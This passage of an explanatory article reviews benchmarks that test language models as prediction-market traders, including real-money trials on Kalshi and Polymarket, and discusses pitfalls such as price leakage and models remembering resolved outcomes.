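The researchers then ran an AI agent with real money on Kalshi for a month and describe its returns as very encouraging. One of the five authors works for Kalshi, and three helped build Prophet Arena.

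### Models trading with their own accounts

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these real-money tests, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the current prices and its holdings, could search the web, and decided what to trade and how much to stake, up to 15% of its account in any one market. The models made 2,916 trades and held 700 positions until settlement.

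| Model | Return after 34 days | Return after 57 days | Settled positions won | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu AI) | −7.2% | −16.0% | 30.9% | 361 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | −4.4% | −20.0% | 51.9% | 424 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | −11.9% | −20.5% | 48.0% | 452 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | −7.2% | −25.9% | 41.0% | 886 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | −25.3% | −30.5% | 28.8% | 664 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | −26.8% | −30.8% | 15.4% | 129 |

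GLM-4.7 lost the least but won a smaller share of its settled positions than three of the models ranked below it, though that share depends on the prices paid. Zhang and colleagues did not score the models' probabilities, so the returns cannot be compared with an accuracy ranking on the same questions.

They attribute the differences in returns to skill, not luck. That is hard to establish from six accounts over eight weeks, because 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions were bets on the weather, and several such bets can depend on the same few days. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February, but five days later it lost 9% of its account in a single session when several related positions settled against it.

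From 9 February, the same six models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could choose any market. They lost only 1.1% on average. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions and lost 1.85% of its account, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% of its settled positions and lost 0.09% of its account. Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades, and its return of zero was the best of the six.

Other tests use simulated money. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) covers American shares and Polymarket contracts at live prices. Cheng, Liu and Long (2026), in *PolyBench*, recorded the news and the available offers for 38,666 Polymarket markets and tested seven models on them. Five lost money, although all of them stated high confidence. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, replayed past Kalshi trading with fees and separate rules for makers and takers. They found that trading often without an edge can lose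 money to costs.

### Prices and answers the model has already seen

Prophet Arena gives models the market price before they forecast. In an experiment on 100 of its events, models given only the prices did almost as well as models also given the news, and models given neither did worst. A Brier score close to the market's may therefore come mostly from the price. Showing the price makes sense if the aim is to measure what a model can add to it, but it hides how well the model forecasts without it.

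A model can also earn simulated returns by trading at a price recorded before it searched for news, as with the injured striker in the section on timing. Prediction Arena collects prices before its models do their research, but the models had to trade at whatever price the exchange offered when the order arrived, so they could not profit from the old price.

The most serious problem is that a model may already know the answer, which distorts returns far more than Brier scores. Suppose a model copies the market on 1,000 questions but remembers one upset that was priced at 5 cents. Its average Brier score improves by 0.0009. With $1 on each question, the bet on the upset makes a $19 profit and adds 1.9 percentage points to the average return.

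Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tried to use settlement dates to separate forecasting from memory. Their benchmark, Resolved Market Forecasting, has 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. Six models, including four Claude models, saw only the questions, without news or prices. About half of the questions settled by the end of 2024 and the rest on or after 30 June 2025. The researchers treat the second group as unknown to all four Claude models.

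But according to the paper's own table, the training data of three of these models extended past that boundary, to July 2025, August 2025 and January 2026. A safe boundary has to come after the latest training cutoff among the models.

There is little sign that memory improved the scores. On the newer questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always stating the base rate. The best was Claude Opus 4.1, the only one whose training data ended before the boundary between older and newer questions. All four did worse on the older questions, which they were more likely to have seen, although those questions may have been harder. Li and colleagues did not compare the models with market prices, so the study doesn't show whether any of them would have made money.

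*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays settled Polymarket markets as they stood the day before they closed. A model can search an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, but the search returns only those written before that cutoff. The researchers take the market price at the same cutoff, so neither the model nor the market has later news. They use nine models released before the test period so that the models cannot have memorized the outcomes. Access to the archive improved the Brier score of eight of them, with the largest improvement from 0.234 to 0.179.

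That improvement is probably larger than it would be on ordinary questions, because the researchers used the known results to choose the markets. They kept those where the archive held strong evidence for the actual outcome. They also balanced the outcomes, keeping 106 markets that settled Yes and 110 that settled No, although 83% of the original markets had settled No.

Balancing Yes and No outcomes makes the set unsuitable for a betting test. If markets were selected only by their result, events priced at 17% would happen about half the time in the set. A trader who knew nothing and bought Yes at that price would nearly triple her money on average.
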